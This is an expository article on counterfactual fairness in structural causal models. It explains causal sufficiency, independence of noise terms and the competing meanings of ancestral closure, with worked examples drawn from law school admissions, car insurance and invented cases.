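# Causal sufficiency and ancestral closure in causal models of fairness

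## Causal models, protected attributes and counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for judging predictions about people, such as how well an applicant will do at law school or whether a borrower will repay a loan. A prediction meets the standard if the person would have received the same one had a protected attribute, such as race or sex, been different. Which attributes count as protected is a legal or moral decision made before any mathematics. The standard is difficult to apply because a table of applicants records how a woman scored, but not how she would have scored as a man. Working that out requires assumptions about what determines sex and about everything the table leaves out.

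If a person had been born a different sex, some of their other attributes would have been different too, so changing only the entry in the sex column is not enough. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, give the example of a man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg. Relabelling him as a woman produces a very untypical woman. One needs an account of which other entries would change and by how much. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) state in *When Worlds Collide* that evaluating "What if I had been born a different sex?" requires a causal model.

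### Structural causal models

The model that most of this literature uses comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, the paper that introduced the standard, set it out as a collection of measured variables, a collection of background variables that none of the measured ones cause, and one equation for each measured variable:

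V_i = f_i(direct causes of V_i, U_i)

This is a structural causal model. The background variable U_i is the noise term of V_i. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes it as standing for all the causes of V_i that the model omits, so despite its name it is not pure chance. The noise term of an exam score, for example, would cover the quality of a student's school as well as a headache on the day. A probability distribution over the noise terms completes the model.

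Each such model has a causal graph, with an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the equation for the second. If an arrow runs from A to X, then A is a parent of X. If a chain of arrows, all pointing forwards, leads from A to X, then A is an ancestor of X and X is a descendant of A. By convention, every variable is also its own descendant. Whether one variable is a direct cause of another depends on which variables the model includes, because adding an intermediate step can turn a parent into a more distant ancestor. The graphs here are acyclic, meaning that no such chain leads from a variable back to itself. Given the values of the noise terms, one can therefore compute every measured variable by working through the equations in order.

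An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a constant and leaves the other equations and all the noise unchanged. Setting a variable differs from observing it. If race affects entrance scores, learning that a student scored 40 gives us evidence about the student's race, but forcing every student's score to 40 gives us none, because scores don't affect race.

### The law school data

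The running example is a survey by the Law School Admission Council covering 163 US law schools and 21,790 students. It records each student's race, sex, LSAT (entrance exam) score, grade-point average before law school, and first-year average grade. A school wants to predict the first-year grade from what it knows at admission. Kusner and colleagues treated both race and sex as protected attributes. Russell and colleagues considered only race, and only black and white students, because that contrast had produced the largest counterfactual differences in the earlier work.

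Let A be race, with 0 for black and 1 for white, let X1 be the entrance score and X2 the earlier grades, and let Y be the first-year grade. The simplest model that Russell and colleagues considered is linear. For the two features it reads, in the notation used here:

X1 = b1 + w1·A + U1

X2 = b2 + w2·A + U2

A third equation of the same form gives Y. The b's are baselines and the w's are the effects of race, and researchers estimate both by linear regression. The equation for race is A = U_A, so nothing else in the model causes race. The graph's only arrows between measured variables go from A to X1, X2 and Y.

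### Computing a counterfactual

Pearl's procedure has three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction. The first step is to infer the noise terms from what is known about the person. The second is to replace the equation for A with the value of interest, and the third is to recompute the other variables with the same noise terms.

This example uses the invented coefficients b1 = 30, w1 = 6, b2 = 3.0 and w2 = 0.2. A black student (A = 0) scored 33 on the entrance exam and has a grade average of 3.4. Abduction gives U1 = 33 − 30 = 3 and U2 = 3.4 − 3.0 = 0.4. The action sets A = 1. Prediction then gives X1 = 30 + 6 + 3 = 39 and X2 = 3.0 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 3.6, the exam score and grade average the student would have had if white, according to the model.

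In this model, the procedure always amounts to adding w1 and w2 to a black student's scores or subtracting them from a white student's. De Lara and colleagues point this out. They also found that when they fitted the linear model to the real data, some of the counterfactual students had grade averages above 4.0, the highest the scale allows. With the invented coefficients, the same happens to any black student whose average is above 3.8. A straight line describes grades only roughly near the top of the scale, so the counterfactuals there are rough too.

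The calculation also carried U1 = 3 unchanged from one world to the other. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who co-wrote the 2017 definition, stresses that an equation of this form already makes a strong assumption, that every setting of A shares a single noise term.

Abduction can leave more than one possible value for the noise. Kusner and colleagues also fitted a model in which an unmeasured variable, the student's "knowledge", affects the entrance score, the earlier grades and the first-year grade, each of which has its own randomness. Many levels of knowledge are then compatible with one student's record, so abduction yields a probability distribution over them, and the last step yields a distribution over counterfactual scores.

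### The definition

Write Ŷ for the prediction, and Ŷ with the subscript A←a for the prediction the person would receive if an intervention set A to a. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every combination of features x and attribute a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a'}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every y and every value a' that A can take. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) still uses the definition in this form. The part after the bar is the same on both sides: it describes the actual person, with her actual features and her actual race or sex. Only the intervention differs. In the linear law school model, where each student has exactly one counterfactual, a predictor that computes its output directly from the scores and race is fair if it gives a black student with scores (x1, x2) the same output as a white student with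 scores (x1 + w1, x2 + w2).

Two predictors illustrate the definition for the invented student. The first, 0.1·X1 + X2, uses only the marks. The second, 0.1·U1 + U2, applies the same weights to the noise terms. The last column of the table adds a different student, who is white and has the same marks as the first student.

| | Black student, actual | Same student, A set to 1 | White student with the same marks |
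|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance score X1 | 33 | 39 | 33 |
| Earlier grades X2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| U1 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| U2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Prediction from marks | 6.7 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Prediction from noise | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

The prediction from marks fails counterfactual fairness because it rises from 6.7 to 7.5 when race changes. The prediction from noise passes, but it ranks the black student above a white student with identical marks, which some readers will find hard to accept as fair. Kusner and colleagues discuss this at length in their supplement. Two people with the same marks but different races must also have different noise terms, so comparing them does not test the definition, which compares each individual with herself under a different race.

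A weaker requirement would be that intervening on A leaves the average prediction unchanged. Kusner and colleagues reject this because a predictor could meet it while discriminating strongly against half of the people and strongly in favour of the other half.

### What a fair predictor may use

The definition is awkward to check directly, but Kusner and colleagues offer a shortcut in their Lemma 1. A predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function of variables that are not descendants of A. To see why, note that intervening on A changes only the equation for A. If W is not a descendant of A, then A appears neither in the equation for W nor in the equations for any of W's ancestors, so W takes the same value in both worlds for any given setting of the noise. Any function of such variables is therefore also unchanged. The permitted variables include the noise terms but not A itself,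 which is its own descendant by convention.

The lemma gives a sufficient condition. A predictor may still take descendants of A as inputs, provided their dependence on A cancels out, and sometimes it needs A as an input to achieve this. Kusner and colleagues illustrate the point with car insurance. Suppose aggressive driving U causes accidents Y and also a taste for red cars X, while members of one racial group A like red cars for unrelated reasons. In linear form, X = αA + βU and Y = γU, with A and U independent. An insurer who regresses accidents on car colour alone gets a multiple of X, and this changes when A changes. An insurer who regresses on both colour and race gets

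Ŷ = (γ/β)·X − (αγ/β)·A = γU

and the race term removes exactly the part of X that race put there. So the common advice to delete the protected attribute from the data, known as fairness through unawareness, makes this predictor unfair. The cancellation is fragile, though. If race also affects accidents directly, or if car colour does, the regression on colour and race picks up that effect and is no longer fair.

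The law school model has a direct arrow from A to Y, so a regression on all the measured variables would not be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues also regard the entrance score and earlier grades as affected by race and sex, so a fair predictor has to use the unmeasured variables. One of their predictors, Fair K, uses the inferred knowledge variable. The other, Fair Add, predicts each student's entrance score and earlier grades from race and sex alone, subtracts these predictions from the actual values, and uses the remainders as estimates of U1 and U2. They compared both with a predictor that used every feature and one that left out only race and sex, training on 80% of the students and testing on the rest. The root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of an error, was 0.873 with every feature, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.918 for Fair Add and 0.929 for Fair K,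 so the fair predictors were modestly less accurate on these data.

Kusner and colleagues used the same experiment to test the two ordinary predictors for fairness. They assumed the knowledge model was true, generated scores from it under actual and altered race and sex, and checked whether the predictions changed. The predictions changed with race but hardly at all with sex, which had only a weak estimated effect on the earlier grades and the entrance score. These results apply to the real world only if the model matches it, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that no data, even from experiments, can fully confirm the equations behind a counterfactual.

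### Demographic parity and the two assumptions

Demographic parity is an older standard that can be checked from predictions and group labels alone, without a causal model. A predictor satisfies it if Ŷ is statistically independent of A, meaning that predictions have the same distribution in every group, P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1). However, it compares groups, so it can hold even when an individual's prediction would be very different if their race were different. Suppose U1 is independent of race and distributed symmetrically around zero, and a predictor outputs U1 for black students and −U1 for white students. Both groups receive the same distribution of predictions, but a black student with U1 = 3 receives a prediction of 3 and would have received −3 if white.

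Whether counterfactual fairness guarantees demographic parity depends on the assumptions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that it does in a model of graduate admissions at Berkeley if there is no confounding, meaning no hidden common cause. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* does not assume this, and notes that a counterfactually fair predictor is not necessarily fair at the group level.

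The invented student's six extra points depend on assumptions of the same kind. With two groups, the regression estimate of w1 is the gap between their average entrance scores, which need not be an effect of race. In a model where race is the only protected attribute, two assumptions together justify treating the gap as an effect of race. De Lara and colleagues describe both as common in the literature. Causal sufficiency means that the model omits no common cause of its variables, which authors usually express as mutual independence of all the noise terms. Ancestral closure means that every variable in the model that causes a protected attribute is itself a protected attribute.

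## What causal sufficiency requires

Causal sufficiency has two standard definitions, one about causes and one about probabilities. Under the causal definition, given by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1993) in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, a set of variables is causally sufficient for a population if it contains every common cause of any two or more of its members, except for causes that take the same value throughout the population. The law school model with race, entrance score, earlier grades and first-year grade is therefore causally sufficient only if nothing outside it affects two of the four. Family income would violate this condition, since money can buy both test preparation and free time for coursework.

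A causally sufficient model may leave out background conditions that everyone shares. For example, US law affects every student in a survey of US students, but it can't explain why their scores differ. To be a common cause of two variables, a third variable must also affect each of them by a route that doesn't pass through the other. If test preparation affects a student's chance of admission only through her entrance score, it is not a common cause of score and admission.

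The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a slightly weaker definition, under which a set is causally sufficient if no omitted variable would, once added, be a direct cause of two members. Suppose school quality affects a student's scores and grades only through her knowledge. A model that includes knowledge can then omit school quality, whereas the literal wording of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines's definition would require including it.

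The definition in terms of probabilities comes from Pearl's framework. Give every variable in the model its own noise term, and require that the noise terms be mutually independent:

P(U_1, …, U_n) = P(U_1) × … × P(U_n)

An acyclic model that meets this requirement is Markovian. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) covers only such models. Independence is an extra assumption, not part of the definition of a structural causal model. De Lara and colleagues, for example, define structural causal models without it.

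A circuit in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* shows why some hidden causes are harmless. Current flows through the output wire only when it flows through both input wires, and the second input carries current 40% of the time, regardless of the first. The circuit looks random to an observer who can't see the second input, because current in the first produces an output only 40% of the time. The observer can safely treat the hidden input as noise because it affects nothing else in their model. If it also affected the first input, the observer would misjudge the first input's effect on the output.

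According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models, Pearl believes that large-scale systems are deterministic, so hidden causes account for all their apparent randomness. A model becomes a useful approximation once it includes enough variables that the causes it omits are independent of one another.

### The common cause principle

Fairness researchers often move directly from the causal definition to the probabilistic one. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, a method for finding discrimination in a set of recorded decisions, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) assume that their model has no hidden common causes and conclude that its noise terms are independent. Inferring independence, which is a fact about frequencies, from this causal assumption requires a further premise.

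The premise comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. According to his common cause principle, if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once we hold that cause fixed. His example is a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling seriously ill on those nights and a 10% chance on other nights, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. The food accounts for the whole excess, because the two illnesses are independent among nights with tainted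 food and among nights with good food.

Suppose a causally sufficient set contains X and Y, with noise terms U_X and U_Y. If a hidden factor caused both noise terms, it would be a common cause of X and Y missing from the set, which sufficiency rules out. If one noise term caused the other, it would also be a missing common cause. So the noise terms have no causal connection, and by Reichenbach's principle they must be independent. Someone who doubts the principle has no reason to accept the conclusion. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines acknowledge that the independence of the exogenous variables is partly a substantive assumption, that causal connections produce statistical dependence, and partly a convention about how to draw graphs. They take dependence among these variables to mean that the graph is incomplete.

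The principle has known exceptions. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose irreducibly random process makes a chemical 80% of the time and releases a pollutant exactly when it makes the chemical. The two occur together on 80% of runs, rather than the 64% expected if they were independent, yet nothing earlier in the process removes the correlation. Glymour replied that no such factory exists. Social data raise more ordinary problems. Two variables may overlap by definition, as a student's overall average and final-year average do, and so be correlated without either causing the other. A common cause may also be recorded too coarsely. If the data list family income only as high or low, differences within each band can still affect both exam scores and grades. Selection can also create dependence without a common cause. If a school admits people for either high marks or athletic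 talent, the two can be correlated among its students even though they are unrelated among applicants.

The inference can also fail in the other direction, because the effects of hidden common causes can cancel out exactly. Suppose H1 and H2 are independent, normally distributed hidden influences with the same variance, and two noise terms are U1 = H1 + H2 and U2 = H1 − H2. The covariance of U1 and U2 is the variance of H1 minus the variance of H2, which is zero. Because U1 and U2 are jointly normal, zero covariance means they are independent, so the model counts as Markovian even though it has two hidden common causes.

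Researchers who infer causal graphs from data usually exclude such coincidences by assuming faithfulness, which means that the only independencies in the data are those that the structure of the graph requires. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that in linear models the coefficients that violate faithfulness form a set of measure zero, so a violation requires an exact balance. Violations are still possible, and a designer can produce one deliberately. The cancellation above would not distort a counterfactual calculation, which uses only the equations and the distribution of the noise terms. The probabilistic definition is therefore the relevant one for computing counterfactuals, while the causal definition is one that people can debate using their knowledge of schools or banks.

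### Mutual and pairwise independence

Checking the noise terms two at a time is not enough. Toss two fair coins, let U1 and U2 record the results, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let U3 be 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. There are four equally likely outcomes:

| U1 | U2 | U3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Knowing that the first coin came up heads doesn't help you guess U3, because the second coin is equally likely to match it or not. The same holds for U2 and U3, and the coins are independent of each other, so every pair of terms is independent. But the three terms are not mutually independent, because any two determine the third. The probability that all three equal 1 is 0, whereas mutual independence would require 1/8.

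The difference between pairwise and joint independence matters for fairness. Suppose U1, U2 and U3 in the table are the noise terms of a protected attribute A and two features, X1 and X2, with no arrows between them, so that A = U1, X1 = U2 and X2 = U3. Intervening on A changes neither feature, so any prediction computed from the features is counterfactually fair. Suppose the prediction is 1 when X1 and X2 differ and 0 when they match. This prediction equals A in every row of the table, so it reveals everyone's protected attribute even though it is counterfactually fair. An analyst who checked only the pairwise correlations among A, X1 and X2 would miss this, because they are all zero.

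To exclude this case, we have to apply Reichenbach's principle to groups of noise terms as well as to pairs, since no pair is correlated. The two coins together are not independent of U3, and the causal connection is that the coins determine U3.

### What follows from independent noise

Independent noise makes a model much easier to work with. Pearl and his colleague Thomas Verma proved in 1991 that in an acyclic model with mutually independent noise terms, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable, and that each factor depends only on that variable's parents. In the simplest law school model, where race is the only parent, this gives

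P(A, X1, X2, Y) = P(A) · P(X1 | A) · P(X2 | A) · P(Y | A)

*Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (Salimi, Howe and Suciu, 2019) allows a causal graph to leave out the exogenous factors as long as they are mutually independent, because an analyst can estimate each factor separately from the data.

We can also use the theorem to read independence off the graph. A path is any sequence of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A variable between the ends of a path is a collider if the arrows on both sides point into it. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that belongs to Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendant in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and in a Markovian model they are then independent given Z.

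In the simplest law school model, the only path between the entrance score and the earlier grades is X1 ← A → X2, and holding race fixed blocks it. If the noise terms are all independent, then among students of the same race, those with high entrance scores should have no better grades than the rest. That is hard to believe, since both measure academic ability. The version in which knowledge affects both the score and the grades avoids this, because the path X1 ← knowledge → X2 stays open when only race is held fixed.

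These rules can fail in a set that omits a common cause. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines do not assume the rules hold for such a set, and Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* states the underlying condition only for sets without hidden common causes.

Independence also simplifies abduction, the step that infers a person's noise terms from her record. Alvarez and Ruggieri update the distribution of each noise term separately. The benefit is hard to see in the linear law school model, where subtraction gives each noise term exactly. But suppose the file records earlier grades only as pass or fail. A pass is then compatible with a range of values for U2. The entrance score contains further information about where in that range the student falls only if U1 and U2 are dependent, in which case the analyst has to model the two together.

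The simplification requires a record that covers every variable in the model. Suppose knowledge is unmeasured. Knowledge and luck on the exam day may be independent in the population, but they become linked once we learn that a student scored 33, because the score is a collider between them. Either she knew a lot and had a bad day, or she knew less and had a good one.

For counterfactual fairness, the most useful consequence is that a difference between groups can be read as an effect of the protected attribute. Let A be the protected attribute, with A = U_A and X = f(A, U_X). If U_A and U_X are independent, people with A = 1 have the same distribution of U_X as everyone else. Setting A to 1 for the whole population would therefore produce the distribution of X already observed among people with A = 1, so the gap in average entrance scores can be read as an effect of race. This requires only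 that the noise of A be independent of the noise of the features, which is a weaker condition than full causal sufficiency. De Lara explains the reasoning with a medical trial, where assigning doses at random guarantees this independence. Nobody assigns race at random, so the independence has to be assumed.

### The same world can pass or fail

Causal sufficiency depends on which variables are in the model, and adding a variable can break it as well as restore it. In the car insurance example, which Kusner and colleagues call the Red Car, a model containing race, car colour and accidents is not causally sufficient, because aggressiveness is a hidden common cause of colour and accidents. Analysts draw a double-headed, or bidirected, arrow between car colour and accidents to mark the dependence between their noise terms. Adding aggressiveness to the model restores sufficiency. So does removing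 accidents, because aggressiveness then affects only car colour and becomes ordinary noise.

The probabilistic definition works only if each variable has its own noise term. Kusner and colleagues allow one background variable to appear in several equations. In the Red Car model, the background variables are then aggressiveness and the noise term for race, which are independent, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the model has no hidden common cause. The model's equations are X = αA + βU and Y = γU. If each variable has its own noise term, the noise of car colour is βU and the noise of accidents is γU, and these are dependent because either one determines the other.

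A hidden common cause can also bias the estimated effects of variables it does not influence. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines point out that when a regressor and the outcome share an unmeasured cause, the estimated effect of any other regressor that directly influences the first one also becomes unreliable. They found no mention of this in about 30 regression textbooks. In the Red Car model, race has no effect on accidents, yet regressing accidents on colour and race gives race the coefficient −αγ/β. If α, β and γ are all positive, an analyst who took this for a causal effect would conclude that belonging to the group that likes red cars protects people from accidents. The coefficient is negative because a member of that group who drives a red car is less likely than other red-car drivers to have chosen it out of aggressiveness.

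The prediction from that regression is still counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues define counterfactual fairness for a model that contains only the protected attribute and the features, and in this example the pair of race and car colour is causally sufficient.

### A hidden cause of the protected attribute

A hidden cause of the protected attribute itself does more damage. Take an invented case in which A is membership of one of two religions, H is which of two regions a person was born in, and X is a test score on an arbitrary scale. H is a fair coin. The probability that A = 1 is 0.8 for people with H = 1 and 0.2 for people with H = 0. The score is

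X = A + 2H + noise

where the noise has mean zero and is independent of A and H. Religion adds 1 point to a person's score, and being born in the better-off region adds 2.

The analyst sees only A and X. Of the people with A = 1, 80% come from the better-off region, so their average score is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6. Of those with A = 0, 20% come from that region, so their average is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The groups differ by 2.2 points, of which 1 is the effect of religion and 1.2 is the effect of region. If the analyst had data only on people born in one region, H would be constant and the gap would be 1. This is why the causal definition of sufficiency exempts causes that do not vary in the population.

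Suppose a person with A = 0 has a score of 5. She would have scored 6 if she had belonged to the other religion but her birthplace and everything else about her background had been the same. An analyst who fits a linear model with independent noise attributes the whole gap in scores to A and estimates that she would have scored 7.2.

The mistake also affects the choice of predictor. The table compares two possible corrections of the score, for this person and for the two groups.

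| | This person, A = 0 | Same person, A set to 1 | Average where A = 0 | Average where A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| X − A | 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| X − 2.2A | 5 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Subtracting the true effect, as in X − A, leaves 2H + noise, which an intervention on religion cannot change. That predictor is counterfactually fair, but its predictions are still 1.2 points higher on average for the group with A = 1, because more of its members come from the better-off region. Subtracting the observed gap, as in X − 2.2A, gives the groups equal averages, but it is not counterfactually fair, because changing this person's religion lowers her prediction from 5 to 3.8. The analyst with the linear model would choose X − 2.2A and believe that it met both standards.

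People who object to X − A because it passes on an advantage of birthplace are objecting to leaving region off the list of protected attributes.

### Why data on two variables cannot refute independence

In this example, enough data can show that the linear model is wrong, but not that there is a hidden cause. Most people with A = 0 have scores centred on 0, with a minority centred on 2, while most people with A = 1 have scores centred on 3, with a minority centred on 1. After subtracting 2.2A, the two groups have the same average, but their distributions are mirror images of each other. If the noise were independent of A and added to its effect, the two distributions would be identical. The analyst can therefore reject the linear equation, but not the assumption that the noise is independent of A, because some other equation with independent noise always fits the data.

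To build that equation, let U be a person's score rank within her own group, as a fraction between 0 and 1, with ties broken at random. Ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in each group, so U is independent of A, however the scores came about. Let f(a, u) be the score at rank u among people with A = a. Then X = f(A, U) reproduces every person's actual score, and so fits the joint distribution of A and X. The construction works for any data on two variables, so no sample, however large, can rule out that X is some function of A and an independent noise term.

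The new equation fits the data perfectly but still gives the wrong counterfactual. Suppose the noise in the example is normal with standard deviation 1. About 27 in 100,000 people with A = 0 score above 5, and the score with the same rank among people with A = 1 is about 6.4, which the new equation gives as the counterfactual. The linear model gave 7.2, and the correct value is 6. Averaged over everyone, the rank model puts the effect of religion at 2.2 points, more than twice its real size. A model in which religion has no effect and hidden causes produce the whole gap would fit the same data equally well.

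Alvarez and Ruggieri call causal sufficiency particularly "deceitful" because hidden common causes are hard to test for and adjust for. They defend the assumption by arguing that the dataset sets the limits of the problem, since they expect it to contain all the relevant information that the classifier used. In their main example, a bank decides on loans from salary and account balance, and a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048 would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852 as a man. The dataset may well contain everything the bank's classifier used. But family wealth could affect both salary and balance without the bank recording it, so the defence is more convincing for the bank's decision than for the counterfactual salary and balance. Alvarez and Ruggieri add that their method can work without the assumption, provided that the counterfactuals are reliable for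 some other reason.

In a model with more than two variables, independence combined with missing arrows has testable consequences, for example that entrance scores and earlier grades are unrelated among students of the same race. A model with only A and X, and an arrow from one to the other, has no missing arrows and so no such consequence to test.

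## What ancestral closure of a protected attribute means

The idea of ancestral closure comes from one paragraph of the 2017 paper by Kusner and colleagues. They consider a protected attribute whose parent in the causal graph is not on the list of protected attributes. Their definition allows a predictor to use that parent. If that seems counterintuitive, they argue, the problem is the list rather than the definition, and one should typically expect the list to include the ancestors of its members. For example, if race is protected and mother's race is a parent of race, then mother's race belongs on the list too.

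An analyst can tell whether a list of protected attributes is ancestrally closed by checking only the parents of each variable on it. This is enough because any chain of arrows from an unprotected variable to a protected one must include an unprotected variable that points directly at a protected one. To close a list, she adds the parents of everything on it, then the parents of those, and stops when the model contains no more. How far back she has to trace race depends on whose race the model records. She can't add a hidden cause, because protected attributes are by definition measured variables.

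### The argument for closure

The paragraph's argument is that the causes of A should be protected too. They are not descendants of A, so a predictor may use them under Lemma 1. But a predictor that uses them can reproduce the discrimination that people wanted to prevent by protecting A.

In any acyclic graph, no cause of A can also be a descendant of A, because that would create a cycle. Apparent exceptions arise when a single variable covers several points in time. For example, the neighbourhood people grow up in can shape their religion, and their religion can shape where they later choose to live. Once the analyst separates childhood neighbourhood from current neighbourhood, the cycle disappears, and only childhood neighbourhood is a cause of religion.

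Kusner and colleagues prove Lemma 1 without assuming that the noise terms are independent. Taken literally, the lemma permits more than the mother's race example suggests, because the noise term of A is a cause of A and therefore a non-descendant. In the law school model, race has the equation A = U_A, so its noise term has the same value as race. A predictor could therefore use race under another name and still meet the lemma's condition. Ancestral closure can't prevent this because it adds only measured variables to the list, and a noise term is not measured. The analyst has to prevent it by using only the noise terms of the features.

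A decision rule that uses a cause of A can reproduce discrimination. Suppose a school admits only applicants whose mothers belong to group 1. Half of the applicants have mothers in group 1 and half in group 0, and 95% of applicants belong to the same group as their mother. The school therefore admits 95% of the applicants in group 1 and 5% of those in group 0. Yet the rule is counterfactually fair with respect to the applicant's own race. If an applicant and her mother both belong to group 0, an intervention on the applicant's race doesn't change her mother's, so the school still rejects her. If mother's race is also a protected attribute, the definition requires the applicant to get the same decision when both races are changed. The rule fails this requirement because the school would then admit her.

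Protecting mother's race has wider effects than having the school ignore it. Suppose mother's race affected her wages, and through them the family's wealth when the applicant was born. Wealth at birth is not a descendant of the applicant's race, so a predictor may use it while the applicant's race is the only protected attribute. Once mother's race is also protected, wealth at birth is a descendant of a protected attribute, and Lemma 1 no longer covers it. The same is true of a sister's race, which is neither a cause nor an effect of the applicant's race but predicts it well.

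In the previous section's example of religion and region, the predictor X − A left a gap of 1.2 points between the religious groups. If the analyst has measured region and treats it as protected too, she must also subtract the 2 points that being born in the better-off region adds to the score. This leaves only the noise, which has the same average in both groups.

But closing the list also leaves fewer variables for building a fair predictor. The least demanding of the three methods that Kusner and colleagues propose uses only measured variables that are not descendants of A, and they warn that many problems have few such variables, if any. Closing the list also removes the ancestors of A and everything else that those ancestors affect.

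### A cause that seems a legitimate input

The weak point of the argument is its last step. The fact that some causes of A can stand in for A doesn't mean that every cause of A deserves protection.

Suppose disability is a protected attribute, and a car insurer wants to predict claims. Drivers with speeding convictions have more crashes, and some crashes leave the driver disabled. This makes past convictions a cause of disability, so ancestral closure would make them protected too, and the insurer could no longer let them affect premiums. Few people would think fairness to disabled drivers requires this.

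Using convictions to set premiums does produce a gap between what disabled drivers and other drivers pay. Suppose a fifth of drivers have convictions, and 4% of them are disabled, compared with 2% of the rest. A third of disabled drivers then have convictions, compared with just under a fifth of other drivers. If the insurer charges an extra $300 for convictions, disabled drivers pay about $41 more on average. But a disabled driver with a clean record pays nothing extra, and one with convictions pays the same extra $300 as any other driver with convictions.

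A mother's race and speeding convictions can have the same position in a causal graph, each with one arrow to the protected attribute and a separate path to the outcome. The difference between them is moral, and the graph does not show it. People object to judging an applicant by her mother's race for much the same reasons they object to judging her by her own. Speeding convictions record what the driver herself did, and they predict claims for reasons unrelated to disability.

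The speeding example counts against turning Kusner and colleagues' advice into a general rule, but it doesn't refute them, because they only said what one should typically expect. Silva agrees. He writes that the modeller can leave an ancestor of A off the list if doing so doesn't seem counterintuitive. She can draw the causal graph before deciding what to protect and then use it to revise the list, adding some ancestors, no ancestors, or variables that are not ancestors.

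*Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) also separates the choice of protected features from the definition of fairness, but it extends protection to descendants rather than ancestors. Under its criterion of "fairness through causal independence", a feature counts as protected if a chain of arrows leads to it from a protected feature. A predictor therefore can't use the descendants of race but can use mother's race, as with a predictor built by Lemma 1. The paper also describes a familiar exception for descendants, the resolving variable, which a protected attribute influences in a way that practitioners accept as non-discriminatory. The example of speeding convictions suggests that ancestors need a similar exception.

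### Five meanings of the term

Later authors adopted the term but defined it with different conditions. The differences are easiest to see in small graphs of region, religion and test scores, with protected attributes in capitals.

For Kusner and colleagues, closure is a judgement about what to protect. Suppose an analyst draws

region → RELIGION → score

and decides that region deserves protection too. She changes the graph to

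REGION → RELIGION → score

and the list is closed. She has made no new claim about the world. Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, a method for scoring features by their contributions to accuracy and discrimination, repeat the mother's race example but list closure among their assumptions. Their wording is still that any parent of A "should be in A".

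De Lara and colleagues define closure as a fact about the model: no variable among the features X is a direct cause of A. The graph

RELIGION → score

meets the condition, and adding an arrow from an unprotected region to religion would violate it. They expect the condition to hold in typical fairness problems because gender, race and age have no observable causes. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) contains an assumption of this kind for data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

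*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* argues that a defendant's charge and count of prior offences cannot cause their age, sex or race, because those attributes are settled first.

For any given graph, the same lists count as closed under this condition and under the advice of Kusner and colleagues. If a list isn't closed, an analyst following the advice reconsiders it, whereas one who has assumed closure has made a false assumption and can't rely on theorems that require closure.

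Hidden causes don't affect closure as De Lara and colleagues define it. If nobody has measured region, the graph becomes

RELIGION → score, RELIGION ↔ score

where the bidirected arrow stands for region. No feature causes religion, so the condition still holds. They exclude the bidirected arrow by a separate condition, that the noise of A is independent of the noise of X. The two conditions together make up relative exogeneity.

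Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, include both conditions in their definition of closure. The protected attributes must have no observable cause and must share no unobserved cause with another variable. The graph with the bidirected arrow therefore fails, but a hidden cause that affects only religion is allowed. They consider the assumption sensible in many settings because nothing could be said to cause someone's gender or many disabilities. The example of the disabled driver shows that this reasoning doesn't cover every disability.

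Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, describe closure as a requirement about measurement. The protected attributes, their parents and all their ancestors must be measured and included in the model. In the graph

teacher → RELIGION → score

where a persuasive teacher affects religion and nothing else, the analyst would have to measure the teacher's influence. They call this a very stringent requirement. Taken literally, it is close to impossible, since something outside the dataset always influences the earliest ancestor in it.

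Their objection to closure requires less than this wording in one respect and more in another. They object that closure rules out spurious variation, meaning an association between A and the outcome that A's own effects don't produce. For that, the analyst doesn't need to measure the teacher's influence, because it creates no such association. But the analyst must protect region as well as measure it, as recommended in the sentence they quote from the 2017 paper, because a measured region still links religion to the score.

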